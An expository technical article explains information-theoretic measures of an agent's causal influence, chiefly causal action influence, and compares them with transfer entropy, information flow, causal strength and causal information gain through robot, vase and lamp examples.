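# Measuring an agent's causal influence: conditional mutual information, empowerment and impact measures

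## Background: causal graphs and information in bits

An agent's causal influence is the difference that its choice of action makes to what happens next. The agent may be a robot, a program playing a game, an animal or a person. Which things an agent can influence changes from moment to moment. For example, a robot arm can move a cup only while the cup is within reach. Several measures quantify this influence, and most of them come from information theory, the mathematics of communication, so they are expressed in bits. They treat the action as a message and the cup's next position as the signal received. If an observer could work out what the arm had done from the cup's movement, and nothing else connects the arm's behaviour with the cup's, then the arm influenced the cup. Causal graphs are the tool for ruling out such other connections.

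### States, actions and entities

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which time moves in steps. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, where the vertical bar means "given". The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Capital letters ($S$, $A$, $S'$) stand for variables, and small letters for their particular values.

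Specifying what an agent influences requires dividing the state into parts. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about training simulated robot arms, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) write the set of possible states as a product $\mathcal{S}_1 \times \ldots \times \mathcal{S}_N$, where each component describes one entity, such as the gripper or the cup. They assume that the division is known in advance and that entities mostly behave independently and interact only occasionally. The first assumption is substantial. A robot that receives camera images has pixels and no list of objects, so somebody has to supply the list or find a way to learn it. Once the list exists, influence over the cup and influence over the door become separate questions.

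### A causal graph over one time step

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to effects. The parents of $Y$ are the variables with an arrow into $Y$, and the graph comes with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. Seitzer and colleagues' graph for a single time step has the current components $S_1, \ldots, S_N$, the action $A$, and the next components $S'_1, \ldots, S'_N$. Arrows run from the current components to the action, because the policy depends on the state. Arrows also run from each current component and from the action to every next component. No arrows connect components within the same step, so components in the model don't affect each other instantaneously.

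Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) explains that an arrow in a causal graph marks only a possible causal connection, while a missing arrow is the strong assumption that there is no influence at all. The graph must therefore include an arrow from action to cup if the gripper could touch the cup in any state, and for the same reason nearly everything in the graph points at everything else. In a particular state, many of these arrows make no difference, and Seitzer and colleagues delete them to get the local causal graph. The arrow from action to cup remains when the gripper is next to the cup, but not when it is across the room. Asking when the agent has influence over the cup then means asking in which states that arrow remains.

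Data alone can give the wrong answer about causation. Suppose a robot opens an umbrella whenever dark clouds gather. Rain follows the umbrella quite reliably, but the umbrella does not cause the rain. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives the simplest version of this case. A common cause $U$ equals 1 with probability $p$, and both $X$ and $Y$ copy it, with no arrow between them. Observing $X = 1$ makes it certain that $Y = 1$, but setting $X$ to 1 leaves the probability that $Y = 1$ at $p$.

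Pearl represents interventions with the do-operator. The intervention $do(X := x)$ deletes whatever normally determines $X$, sets $X$ to the constant $x$, and leaves the rest of the model alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where the knob sets the gas level, the gas level and igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If the knob is on high and someone forces the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare instead of well done. The knob and the gas level stay where they were, because the effects of an intervention travel only in the direction of the arrows.

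*From Dependence to Causation* (Lopez-Paz, 2016) describes observing as filtering, in which we keep the samples where $X$ happened to equal $x$ and compute statistics on those. Intervening changes the mechanism that sets $X$, which produces a new distribution. If $X$ has no parents, observing and intervening give the same result. This is why it helps to draw an agent's actions at random, without regard to the state, as a medical trial assigns patients to a drug by coin toss. A randomly drawn action has no parents, so any dependence between it and the cup's next position must come through the arrow from the action to the position.

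Holding the whole current state fixed also works in this graph, because every indirect route from the action to the next state passes through the current one. It stops working if part of the state is hidden. For example, someone who cannot see the clouds will wrongly conclude that carrying an umbrella causes rain.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The bit comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, who credited the word to J. W. Tukey. A switch with two stable positions can store one bit, and $N$ such switches can store $N$ bits. Learning that an event of probability $p$ has happened yields $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rarer events yield more. Entropy is the average of this over everything that might happen, and it measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks:

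$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among ten equally likely options has $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because guessing heads is right 90% of the time. The notation $h(p)$ means the entropy of a two-valued variable that takes one of its values with probability $p$, so $h(0.1) = 0.469$.

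The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and positive otherwise. Scarlett (2025), in the lecture notes *Information Theory*, interprets it as the average number of extra bits per symbol that a compression scheme designed for $Q$ uses when the data follow $P$. With $P$ the nine-in-ten coin and $Q$ a fair one, the divergence is 0.531 bits. Swapping the two gives 0.737 bits, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

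Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy of $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. Two independent coins share 0 bits, and a fair coin shares 1 bit with a perfect copy of itself. Noise reduces the information shared. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1000 binary symbols a second, and one in a hundred is received wrongly. The line conveys 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong.

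The same quantity has a second form, which suits the study of influence better:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x p(x)\, D\big(P_{Y \mid x} \,\|\, P_Y\big)$$

If $X$ is an action and $Y$ is the cup's next position, each term compares what happens after one action with what happens on average across all actions. If every action leads to the same distribution over next positions, every term is zero.

Mutual information is symmetric, $I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$, so it doesn't show which variable affects the other, or whether either does. In the common-cause example with $p = 1/2$, the observed mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is one bit, but it falls to zero when $X$ is set by a coin toss. In *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) warn about using ordinary information measures to judge causal influence where there may be hidden common causes. In *Empowerment*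 (2013), a survey of one family of influence measures, Salge, Glackin and Polani deal with this problem by building intervention into the definition. Their formula uses the probabilities of $Y$ that result from setting $X$ rather than from observing it.

### Conditioning on the state, and channel capacity

Conditional mutual information is the information two variables share once a third is known:

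$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X, Z) = \sum_z p(z)\, I(X;Y \mid Z = z)$$

The sum on the right averages the pointwise form, $I(X;Y \mid Z = z)$ for one fixed value $z$, over the values of $Z$. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin toss and $Z$ is 0 or 1 equally often. When $Z = 1$, $Y$ equals $X$, and when $Z = 0$, $Y$ is a separate coin toss. The pointwise values are 1 bit for $Z = 1$ and 0 bits for $Z = 0$, so the average is 0.5 bits.

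Conditioning on another variable can reveal influence that mutual information alone misses. Suppose a robot can press a button that turns a lamp off if it was on, and on if it was off. If the lamp starts out on half the time, knowing whether the robot pressed the button doesn't help predict whether the lamp ends up on, so the mutual information is zero. Once we also know how the lamp started, the press determines how it ends up. If the robot presses the button half the time, the conditional mutual information is therefore 1 bit. Salge and colleagues make the general point that a measure can miss influence when it lumps different states together.

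Channel capacity takes the noise in a channel, $p(y \mid x)$, as fixed and looks for the best way of using it:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

A channel that flips each binary symbol with probability 0.1 has a capacity of 0.531 bits per use, which a sender achieves by using 0 and 1 equally often. A sender who uses 1 only a tenth of the time gets 0.211 bits per use through the same channel. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing and colleagues (2012) explain that mutual information measures the dependence that the actual inputs produce, while capacity measures the strongest dependence that the channel could produce. They prefer mutual information as a measure of causal strength because it reflects the changes that really occur. Empowerment instead uses capacity, measured from an agent's next actions to what it later senses.

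### A button and a lamp

Suppose a robot can press "on" or "off" on a panel, and the lamp ends up in the chosen state with probability 0.9. The robot picks each button half the time. Before anyone knows which button it pressed, the lamp's next state is on with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. After learning which button it was, the remaining uncertainty is

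$$h(0.1) = 0.1 \log_2 10 + 0.9 \log_2 \tfrac{10}{9} = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The button therefore carries $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits, or 0.53 for short.

If the robot is moved to the far side of the room, it can go through the same motions, but the lamp's next state has the same distribution whichever motion it makes, so the information is 0 bits. This is true whether the lamp stays dark all evening or a child is switching it on and off at random. The child makes the lamp's next state uncertain, with an entropy of up to 1 bit, but none of that uncertainty comes from the robot.

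If the robot is within reach of the panel 1% of the time, the conditional mutual information averaged over states is $0.01 \times 0.531 + 0.99 \times 0$, or about 0.005 bits. A robot that is always within reach, but whose buttons work only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, has the same average. The average therefore doesn't distinguish good control on rare occasions from almost no control all the time. The pointwise values distinguish the two robots, because they are 0.53 or 0 bits for the first, depending on where it stands, and 0.005 bits everywhere for the second.

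This matters in practice because a robot arm that has not yet learned its task seldom touches the object it is supposed to move, and the few moments when it does are the ones worth learning from. Seitzer and colleagues therefore use the pointwise form, with actions drawn uniformly at random, and call it causal action influence.

### A robot beside a vase

Some researchers have used measures of this kind as rewards. Seitzer and colleagues, for example, gave simulated robot arms a bonus for reaching states where their actions could move an object. Others have proposed using them as penalties, hoping that an agent with less influence would cause fewer side effects, meaning changes that its task did not require.

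This hope needs checking against the fact that bits leave out meaning and importance. Shannon wrote on his first page that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Scarlett's notes likewise start from information as a function of probability alone, without regard to importance. Leaving these out is sensible for a telephone line, where the engineer has to carry trivial and urgent calls equally well, but less obviously so for an agent acting in someone's house.

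In a simple example, a robot stands beside a vase and has ten available actions. Nine always leave the vase standing, and one always knocks it over and breaks it. The entity of interest is the vase, which has two possible next states, standing and broken. The robot's policy determines how often it takes the action that breaks the vase. The mutual information between the action and the vase's next state depends on that frequency, not on how valuable the vase is.

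## Conditional mutual information as a measure of influence

The robot's influence over the vase, as measured so far, depends on how often it takes the action that breaks it. That is awkward for a measure of what the robot can do, since a careful robot and a clumsy one standing in the same spot have the same arms. Seitzer and colleagues remove the dependence by leaving the robot's own policy out of the calculation. They suppose that the robot draws its action uniformly at random from everything it could do, and ask how many bits that action would carry about an entity's next state. For entity $j$ in state $s$, causal action influence (CAI) is

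$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s)$$

### From the definition to an average of divergences

Mutual information can be written as the divergence between two joint distributions: the actual one, and the one that would hold if the two variables were independent. With the state fixed at $s$, and $\pi(a)$ as the probability of action $a$, this is

$$C^j(s) = \sum_{a,\,s'_j} p(s'_j, a \mid s) \log_2 \frac{p(s'_j, a \mid s)}{p(s'_j \mid s)\, \pi(a)}$$

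The probability that the robot takes action $a$ and the entity ends up in $s'_j$ is $\pi(a)\, p(s'_j \mid s, a)$. Substituting this cancels $\pi(a)$ inside the logarithm and leaves it as a weight outside:

$$C^j(s) = \sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'_j} p(s'_j \mid s, a) \log_2 \frac{p(s'_j \mid s, a)}{p(s'_j \mid s)} = \sum_a \pi(a)\, D\big(P_{S'_j \mid s, a} \,\|\, P_{S'_j \mid s}\big)$$

The distribution $P_{S'_j \mid s}$ is what an observer would expect who knew the state but not the action, so it is the average of the outcomes over all actions. (Averaging $C^j(s)$ over states gives the causal strength that Janzing and colleagues define for an arrow, provided the policy ignores the state.)

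For the vase, each of the ten actions has probability 0.1, so the average outcome is a 90% chance of standing and a 10% chance of broken. The knocking action makes "broken" certain, and its divergence from the average is $\log_2(1/0.1) = 3.32$ bits. Each of the other actions makes "standing" certain, for a divergence of $\log_2(1/0.9) = 0.15$ bits. The influence is

$$C^{\text{vase}}(s) = 0.1 \times 3.32 + 0.9 \times 0.15 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

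About 70% of this information comes from the one action that breaks the vase. Each harmless action also contributes a little, because learning that the robot took it rules out a one-in-ten chance of breakage.

### The local causal graph

The idea of a separate causal graph for each situation comes from Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. In their billiards example, any ball might hit any other at some point in the game, but at most moments hardly any of them are touching. They quote the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that "there are (almost) no true zeros". They therefore restrict the model to a region where some of the connections are inactive. For a robot with two arms, restricting the model to states in which the arms are far apart removes the arrows between left and right, so we can study each arm separately.

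Seitzer and colleagues shrink the region to a single state $s$ and require the local graph to be causally minimal, which means it contains only active arrows. An arrow is active if the variable at its head still depends on the variable at its tail once all the other parents are known. The paper calls the agent "in control" of entity $j$ in state $s$ if the arrow $A \to S'_j$ is present under every policy with full support, meaning one that gives every available action a nonzero probability.

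This is a weak sense of control. A robot that can nudge a heavy door by a millimetre, but can't open it, counts as being in control of the door. If Gelman is right about zeros, a robot arm waving on one side of a room is, strictly speaking, also in control of a cup on the other side, because it slightly disturbs the air around the cup. In practice, anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to pick a threshold and treat smaller values as zero.

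### Two propositions

Seitzer and colleagues prove two results that connect the arrow to a measurable quantity. First, the local graph for $s$ contains the arrow $A \to S'_j$ if and only if $A$ and $S'_j$ are dependent given $S = s$.

Suppose the action and the entity's next state are dependent given the current state $s$. Then some open route in the causal graph must connect them. Holding the current state fixed blocks the route through it, and a route through another entity's next state would need an arrow within a single time step, which the graph doesn't have. The only remaining route is the direct arrow. Conversely, suppose the local graph contains that arrow. The deletion procedure removes every arrow that makes no difference, so this one makes a difference, and the two variables are dependent. Since mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, $C^j(s)$ is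 positive exactly when the arrow exists.

By the second proposition, if the action and the entity's next state are dependent under some policy, they are dependent under every full-support policy. Testing one full-support policy is therefore enough to determine whether they are dependent under any policy.

The proof uses the fact that the policy determines how often the agent takes each action, but not what each action does. If the entity's next state depends on the action under some policy, then there are two actions the agent sometimes takes that lead to different distributions over that state. A full-support policy takes every action with nonzero probability, including these two, so the next state depends on the action under that policy as well. So if the next state is independent of the action under one full-support policy, it is independent under every policy. It is therefore enough to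 test one such policy, and the uniform policy is a convenient choice.

Without full support, a value of zero doesn't show that the agent has no influence. If the robot always takes the same action in $s$, the outcome distribution averaged over actions is the same as the distribution for that action, so the divergence between them and the measured influence are both zero. The table gives the results for the vase when the robot knocks it over with different probabilities.

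| Probability of knocking | Term for knocking (bits) | Term for each harmless action (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never taken | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 (uniform) | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | never taken | 0 |

A robot that never touches the vase and a robot that always breaks it both get zero, although both could have done otherwise. Every row in between correctly shows that the robot has control over the vase, but the number of bits varies from row to row. The second proposition guarantees that the uniform policy correctly detects whether there is any influence, but it doesn't establish how much there is.

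### But-for causes and moving away

Whether an agent *can* affect something is a different question from whether a particular action *did*. The second is a question of actual causation, which people usually answer by imagining what would normally have happened without the action. Seitzer and colleagues consider this hard to program because what is normal depends on how everyone else in the world behaves, and because the agent needs some way of doing nothing, which not every agent has. They turn instead to the "but-for" test from law, which says that an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action.

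Suppose a robot arm is next to a cup and moves away, and the cup stays where it was. If the arm had moved towards the cup, the cup would be somewhere else. By this test, moving away therefore caused the cup to stay put, and by the same argument every action open to the arm is a cause of where the cup ends up. Seitzer and colleagues accept this odd result, and conclude that the test can only show whether the agent has influence in a given situation, not which of its actions exert it.

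In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) argue that but-for reasoning counts too many things as causes. In their example, a pusher moves a block from position 50 to position 52 while an obstacle sits behind it at position 20. The block would not have moved if the obstacle had been directly in front of it, so the obstacle's actual position counts as a cause of the movement. It would still count if the obstacle were three million metres away. They compare this to the Queen of England problem, a standard example in which your neglected flowers wither and the Queen is a cause because she could have watered them. Their method finds the regions of the state space where the obstacle's position makes no difference and does not count it as a cause there.

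Causal action influence avoids the problem of the distant obstacle because it holds the whole current state fixed and varies only the action over a single step. No action the Queen can take in her palace will water your flowers in the next second. But a smaller version of the problem remains because the measure counts every available action, including ones the agent would never choose. For example, the careful robot has 0.47 bits of influence over the vase because of an arm swing it will never make.

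The graphs of Pitis and colleagues can give a different result for the arm and the cup, because they allow the region to restrict actions as well as states. Within the region "the arm is next to the cup and moving away", nothing the arm does moves the cup, so the graph has no arrow from the arm to the cup. I don't think the two graphs really conflict, because one describes what this kind of movement does and the other describes what the arm could do from where it is.

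Some methods rate single actions. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes one term of the average, the divergence for a particular action, and calls it that action's causal effect. The agent then skips low-scoring actions while it explores. This is a reasonable way to weed out redundant actions, but the score doesn't reliably show which actions are causes, because it depends on the policy. In the table above, knocking scores 3.32 bits when it is rare and 0.15 when it is common, though it does the same thing to the vase each time. An action can also score zero and still matter. Suppose a lamp has three buttons, "on", "off" and "random", where the last turns the lamp on half the time. If the agent presses each equally often, the lamp ends up on half the time overall. Pressing "random" gives the same odds, so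 it scores zero, yet pressing it instead of "on" halves the chance of light. The score measures how unusual an action's outcome is, and Seitzer and colleagues use it this way when they have a robot try the action whose predicted outcome differs most from the average.

### What noise does

Like any mutual information, causal action influence is also the entropy before we know the action minus the entropy afterwards:

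$$C^j(s) = H(S'_j \mid s) - H(S'_j \mid A, s)$$

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd treat a controller as a communication channel and call the second term the "control loss", the variation that the controller can't remove by choosing its action.

With the robot alone in the room, there is no control loss because each action determines the outcome, so the robot's influence equals the first term, $h(0.1) = 0.47$ bits. If a cat is also present and knocks over a standing vase 10% of the time, the chance that the vase ends up broken rises to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, and the first term rises to $h(0.19) = 0.70$ bits. But there is now a control loss of $0.9 \times h(0.1) = 0.42$ bits, because the cat may still knock over the vase after any harmless action. The robot's influence therefore falls to 0.28 bits. If the cat knocks over a standing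 vase half the time, the vase's final state is almost maximally uncertain, at 0.99 bits, and the robot's influence is only 0.09 bits.

Touchette and Lloyd prove that the control loss can't exceed the entropy of the noise. When the cat strikes 10% of the time, its choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The loss is slightly smaller, 0.42 bits, because the cat's choice makes no difference when the robot has already broken the vase. Touchette and Lloyd also define a much stronger kind of control than Seitzer and colleagues do. A system is perfectly controllable from a state if, for every possible next state, some action leads there with certainty. When the robot is alone and the vase is standing, the system meets this condition, since the robot can guarantee either outcome. With the cat around, the robot can guarantee a broken vase but not an intact one, though it is still "in control" in Seitzer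 and colleagues' weaker sense.

Too little noise causes a different problem when positions are continuous. Suppose the robot's random choice of push spreads a cup's next position over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If bell-curve noise with the same standard deviation is added, the influence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 1) = 0.5$ bits. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 1 mm, the influence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 100) = 3.33$ bits, and with no noise it is infinite. Touchette and Lloyd handle such cases by rounding positions to a chosen precision. *CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which uses causal action influence to train a four-legged robot to push boxes, models the box's next position as a bell curve of fixed width. In both cases, the number of bits depends partly on a precision the researchers chose.

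### Hidden parts of the state

Unobserved common causes, like the clouds in the umbrella example, are a problem for causal action influence too. Seitzer and colleagues list the need for a fully observed state as the first limitation of their work. Collecting more data may not help, because some causal effects can't be worked out from observations alone, as Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*.

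Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, construct a case in which a hidden cause makes a variable the agent can't affect look more controllable than one it can. The hidden variable $C$ affects both the agent's action and a "distractor", while the action affects a true state variable with some noise. For example, let $C$ have variance 1, let the action and the distractor each equal $C$ plus independent noise of variance 0.1, and let the true variable equal the action plus noise of variance 1. The action then has 1.26 bits of mutual information with the distractor and only 0.54 bits with the true variable. If the agent draws its actions at random, the mutual information between the action and the distractor is zero.

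They also tested this in three simulated control tasks, adding 12 distractors to what the agent observed and scoring how well each method picked out the variables the agent could affect (1 is perfect). Choosing variables by their mutual information with the actions scored 0.92 without a hidden process. When a hidden process drove both the actions and the distractors, this method scored 0.40 and accepted 8.5 of the 12 distractors on average. A test that compared ordinary behaviour with uniformly random actions scored about 0.95 with the hidden process and 0.93 without it. A method that conditioned on the current state, which is closer to causal action influence, scored 0.46 with the hidden process and 0.50 without it. Since it did badly in both cases, the small difference is weak evidence about how much conditioning helps.

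These results matter for causal action influence because its formula uses a uniform distribution over actions even when the robot didn't act at random. The formula also contains $p(s'_j \mid s, a)$, which Seitzer and colleagues learn from all of the robot's experience, including actions that its policy chose. If those choices depended on something missing from the recorded state, the learned probabilities can contain a false influence, and averaging uniformly over actions won't remove it.

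Acting at random prevents false influence, but it can't reveal influence that the missing information conceals. The button that switches a lamp to its opposite state still carries zero bits for an observer who doesn't know whether the lamp was on. Seitzer and colleagues accounted for this in a task where the robot's table turns by 45 degrees over 25 steps, carrying the object with it, and then pauses for 5. They included in the state the table's angle, its speed and how far it was about to turn, so that the robot could predict this movement and separate it from its own effects.

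### The division into entities

The measured influence also depends on which entities we choose and how we describe them. Suppose four of the robot's ten actions knock the vase over, each in a different direction. If the vase's state is just "standing" or "broken", the influence is $h(0.4) = 0.97$ bits. If the state also records which way the vase fell, the influence is 1.77 bits.

Influence can also vanish when we divide something into parts and measure each part separately. Suppose a robot controls a switch that makes two lamps either match or differ, and chance picks between the two arrangements that fit, with equal probability. Each lamp is on half the time whatever the robot does, so the robot has zero influence over each lamp but 1 bit of influence over the pair. This example strictly breaks the model's rules. The graph has no arrows within a time step, so the lamps' next states should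 be independent given the current state and action. But a real robot's designer could easily make such a division without noticing.

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) rely more heavily on the division in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*. Using recordings of a robot in a kitchen, they sort the entities at each moment by whether their influence value exceeds a threshold. They then create new training examples by swapping entities that don't exceed it between recordings, for instance putting a closed microwave into a scene where it had been open. This further assumes that objects rarely affect each other, which is plausible for a microwave and a cabinet but would fail on a billiard table, where a ball that the player can't reach may be about to be hit by one that the player can reach.

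### A single time step

Causal action influence measures only an action's effect on the next step, so it misses effects that take longer. Suppose the robot can push a trolley that will roll across the room and hit the vase two steps later. When the robot decides whether to push, the vase will still be standing at the next step either way, so the robot's measured influence over the vase is zero. Once the trolley is rolling out of reach, the vase will break whatever the robot does, so the measured influence is zero again, even though the robot's push caused the break.

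Looking at the trolley as well would help, since the robot does influence it. Seitzer and colleagues suggest extending the method to influence between entities, which would make it possible to follow a chain from robot to trolley to vase. Another option is to measure over several time intervals. In their work on hidden causes, Liu and colleagues compare observations 1, 5 and 10 steps apart, because an effect that passes through several variables may not show up until enough steps have passed.

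### The uniform distribution

The uniform distribution makes the measure independent of the agent's habits, but dependent on how the programmer lists the actions. If the programmer gives the robot ninety more harmless actions, such as different ways of waving, the chance of knocking over the vase falls to one in a hundred. The influence drops from 0.47 to 0.08 bits, though the robot can do exactly what it could before. If the programmer instead merges all the harmless actions into one, leaving "knock" and "don't knock", the influence rises to 1 bit. Continuous actions have the same problem, because a uniform choice of motor force is generally not a uniform choice of speed.

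The measure also depends on which actions are really available. The robot in *CAIMAN* receives commands to move at a certain velocity, but its legs can't carry out every command from every state. For example, a robot trotting forwards can't be going backwards an instant later. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat the velocity that the robot achieves as its action, and draw it uniformly from a limited range around the current velocity. They set the width of this range by experiment. This avoids counting influence that the robot can't physically exert. But if the range is too narrow, it leaves out actions that the robot could take, and zero bits no longer guarantees that the robot has no influence.

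We could instead use a distribution over actions that maximizes the mutual information. In the vase example, the robot would knock the vase over half the time, which gives 1 bit no matter how many ways the robot can wave. This maximum is the channel capacity from action to vase, and empowerment is based on this kind of quantity.

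## Other measures of causal strength and the cases that separate them

Causal action influence compares what follows one action with what follows an average action, while holding the current state fixed. Other measures differ in what they hold fixed and in whether they use interventions or only observations. Even in systems of two or three coin tosses, one measure can give one bit of influence where another gives zero.

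### Transfer entropy

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, wanted to tell from two recordings, such as a heart rate and a breathing rate, which one drives the other. Delaying one recording gives mutual information a direction, but two systems with a shared history or a shared input can still look as if they were exchanging information. Schreiber therefore conditioned on the target's own past, and called the result transfer entropy:

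$$T_{X \to Y} = I\big(Y_{t+1}; X_t^{(l)} \mid Y_t^{(k)}\big) = \sum p\big(y_{t+1}, y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big) \log_2 \frac{p\big(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)}, x_t^{(l)}\big)}{p\big(y_{t+1} \mid y_t^{(k)}\big)}$$

Here $y_t^{(k)}$ is the last $k$ values of $Y$. The quantity measures how much the past of $X$ improves a forecast of $Y$ that already uses the past of $Y$.

In heart and breath recordings from a sleeping patient with sleep apnea, Schreiber found that delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart. Schreiber added that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger. Conditioning on a common trigger removes its effect, but we can do that only if we know what the trigger is and have recorded it.

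### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare the problem to tracking water through a river. The usual method is to add a dye that the river doesn't normally contain and see where it turns up. Likewise, one could inject random noise into one part of a system and look for it in the others. The comparison breaks down because amounts of water add up and amounts of information don't, so the injected noise doesn't directly measure what flows when nobody is interfering. Ay and Polani instead calculate the flow from a causal graph, using interventions where mutual information uses observations:

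$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_x p(x)\, D\Big(P_{Y \mid do(x)} \,\Big\|\, \sum_{x'} p(x')\, P_{Y \mid do(x')}\Big)$$

Information flow measures how much $Y$ would reveal about $X$ if someone set $X$ from outside, choosing each value as often as it naturally occurs. A second version, $I(X \to Y \mid do(Z))$, measures the flow from $X$ to $Y$ after another variable $Z$ is set. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) argues that information flow, unlike standard measures of direct and indirect effects, can't be stated as the answer to a concise causal question.

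### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues, in *Quantifying causal influences*, think of each arrow in a causal graph as a wire. To measure the strength of $X \to Y$, they cut the wire and feed the loose end with random values, drawn from the overall distribution of $X$ and independent of everything else. If $Z$ stands for the other direct causes of $Y$, the behaviour of $Y$ after the cut is

$$P^{\text{cut}}(y \mid z) = \sum_{x'} p(y \mid x', z)\, p(x')$$

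Causal strength is the divergence between the system's original joint distribution and the one after the cut:

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X \to Y} = D\big(P \,\|\, P^{\text{cut}}\big) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\, D\big(P_{Y \mid x,z} \,\|\, P^{\text{cut}}_{Y \mid z}\big)$$

The second form follows because the cut changes only the conditional distribution of $Y$ given its causes. The other factors are the same in both joint distributions, so they cancel inside the logarithm.

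Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random. The arrow's strength is how much this would change the pattern of infections, given people's ages and intentions.

### Causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, start from entropy. They ask how much more certain $Y$ would become, compared with how things are now, if we set $X$:

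$$I_c(Y \mid do(X \sim X')) = H(Y) - \sum_x p_{X'}(x)\, H(Y \mid do(X := x))$$

The distribution $p_{X'}$, called the intervention protocol, gives the probability of each setting. Suppose a lamp is on half the time, and we plan to press "on" every time on a panel that always works. The gain is 1 bit, because the lamp's state changes from unpredictable to certain. The mutual information between the press and the lamp under this plan would be zero, because the press never varies.

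Because the gain is measured relative to the present, it can be negative, as Simoes and colleagues showed in 2024. If the lamp is always dark and we press a button that turns it on half the time, the gain is −1 bit. The gain can also be zero even when there is a real effect. Suppose the buttons work 90% of the time and somebody always presses "on", so the lamp is on 90% of the time. Pressing "off" instead would cut this to 10%, but the entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the gain is zero.

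Unlike mutual information, this gain can grow along a chain of causes. In a version of their example, a robot sends a ball left or right equally often. A ball sent left drops into one of two pockets at random, and a ball sent right drops into a third. The pocket then determines whether a light shows "left" or "right". If we make the robot always send the ball left, the entropy of the pocket falls from 1.5 bits to 1, a gain of half a bit. The entropy of the light falls from 1 bit to 0, a gain of one bit, even though the light is further down the chain.

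### A lamp with a toggle button

Let $X$ and $Z$ be independent fair coin tosses, and let $Y = X \text{ xor } Z$, so $Y$ is 1 when $X$ and $Z$ differ. This is the button that switches a lamp to its opposite state, where $X$ is the press, $Z$ is the lamp's old state and $Y$ is its new state. As before, $X$ and $Y$ share no information until we know $Z$, when they share 1 bit.

Setting $X$ from outside leaves $Y$ at fifty-fifty, so information flow and causal information gain are both zero. Information flow rises to 1 bit if we also set $Z$. Transfer entropy is 1 bit because $Z$ belongs to the lamp's own past. Causal strength is also 1 bit because cutting the wire from the button would make the lamp's state unpredictable.

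If $Z$ were instead a second person's button, pressed at random each step, the lamp's past would no longer help and transfer entropy would be zero. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) uses a "complete" transfer entropy that also conditions on the other contributing sources, which recovers the missing bit. This version is closer to causal action influence, which Seitzer and colleagues describe as similar to a one-step transfer entropy that conditions on the full state.

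By symmetry, $Z$ also has a causal strength of 1 bit over $Y$, even though $Y$ has only 1 bit of entropy. So causal strengths aren't shares of a total, and *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that Janzing and colleagues never meant them to be. *Information Flows?* (2015) similarly criticizes transfer entropy for attributing influence to a single source when that influence can't be located in any one source. In the toggle, for example, neither the press nor the old state alone carries any information about the result.

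### Two variables that copy each other

Suppose that at every step $X$ takes the value $Y$ just had, and $Y$ takes the value $X$ just had. Both start at 0 or both start at 1, with equal probability. The past of $Y$ predicts $Y$ perfectly, so the past of $X$ adds nothing, and transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Yet each variable determines the other's next value. Information flow, causal strength and causal information gain are all 1 bit.

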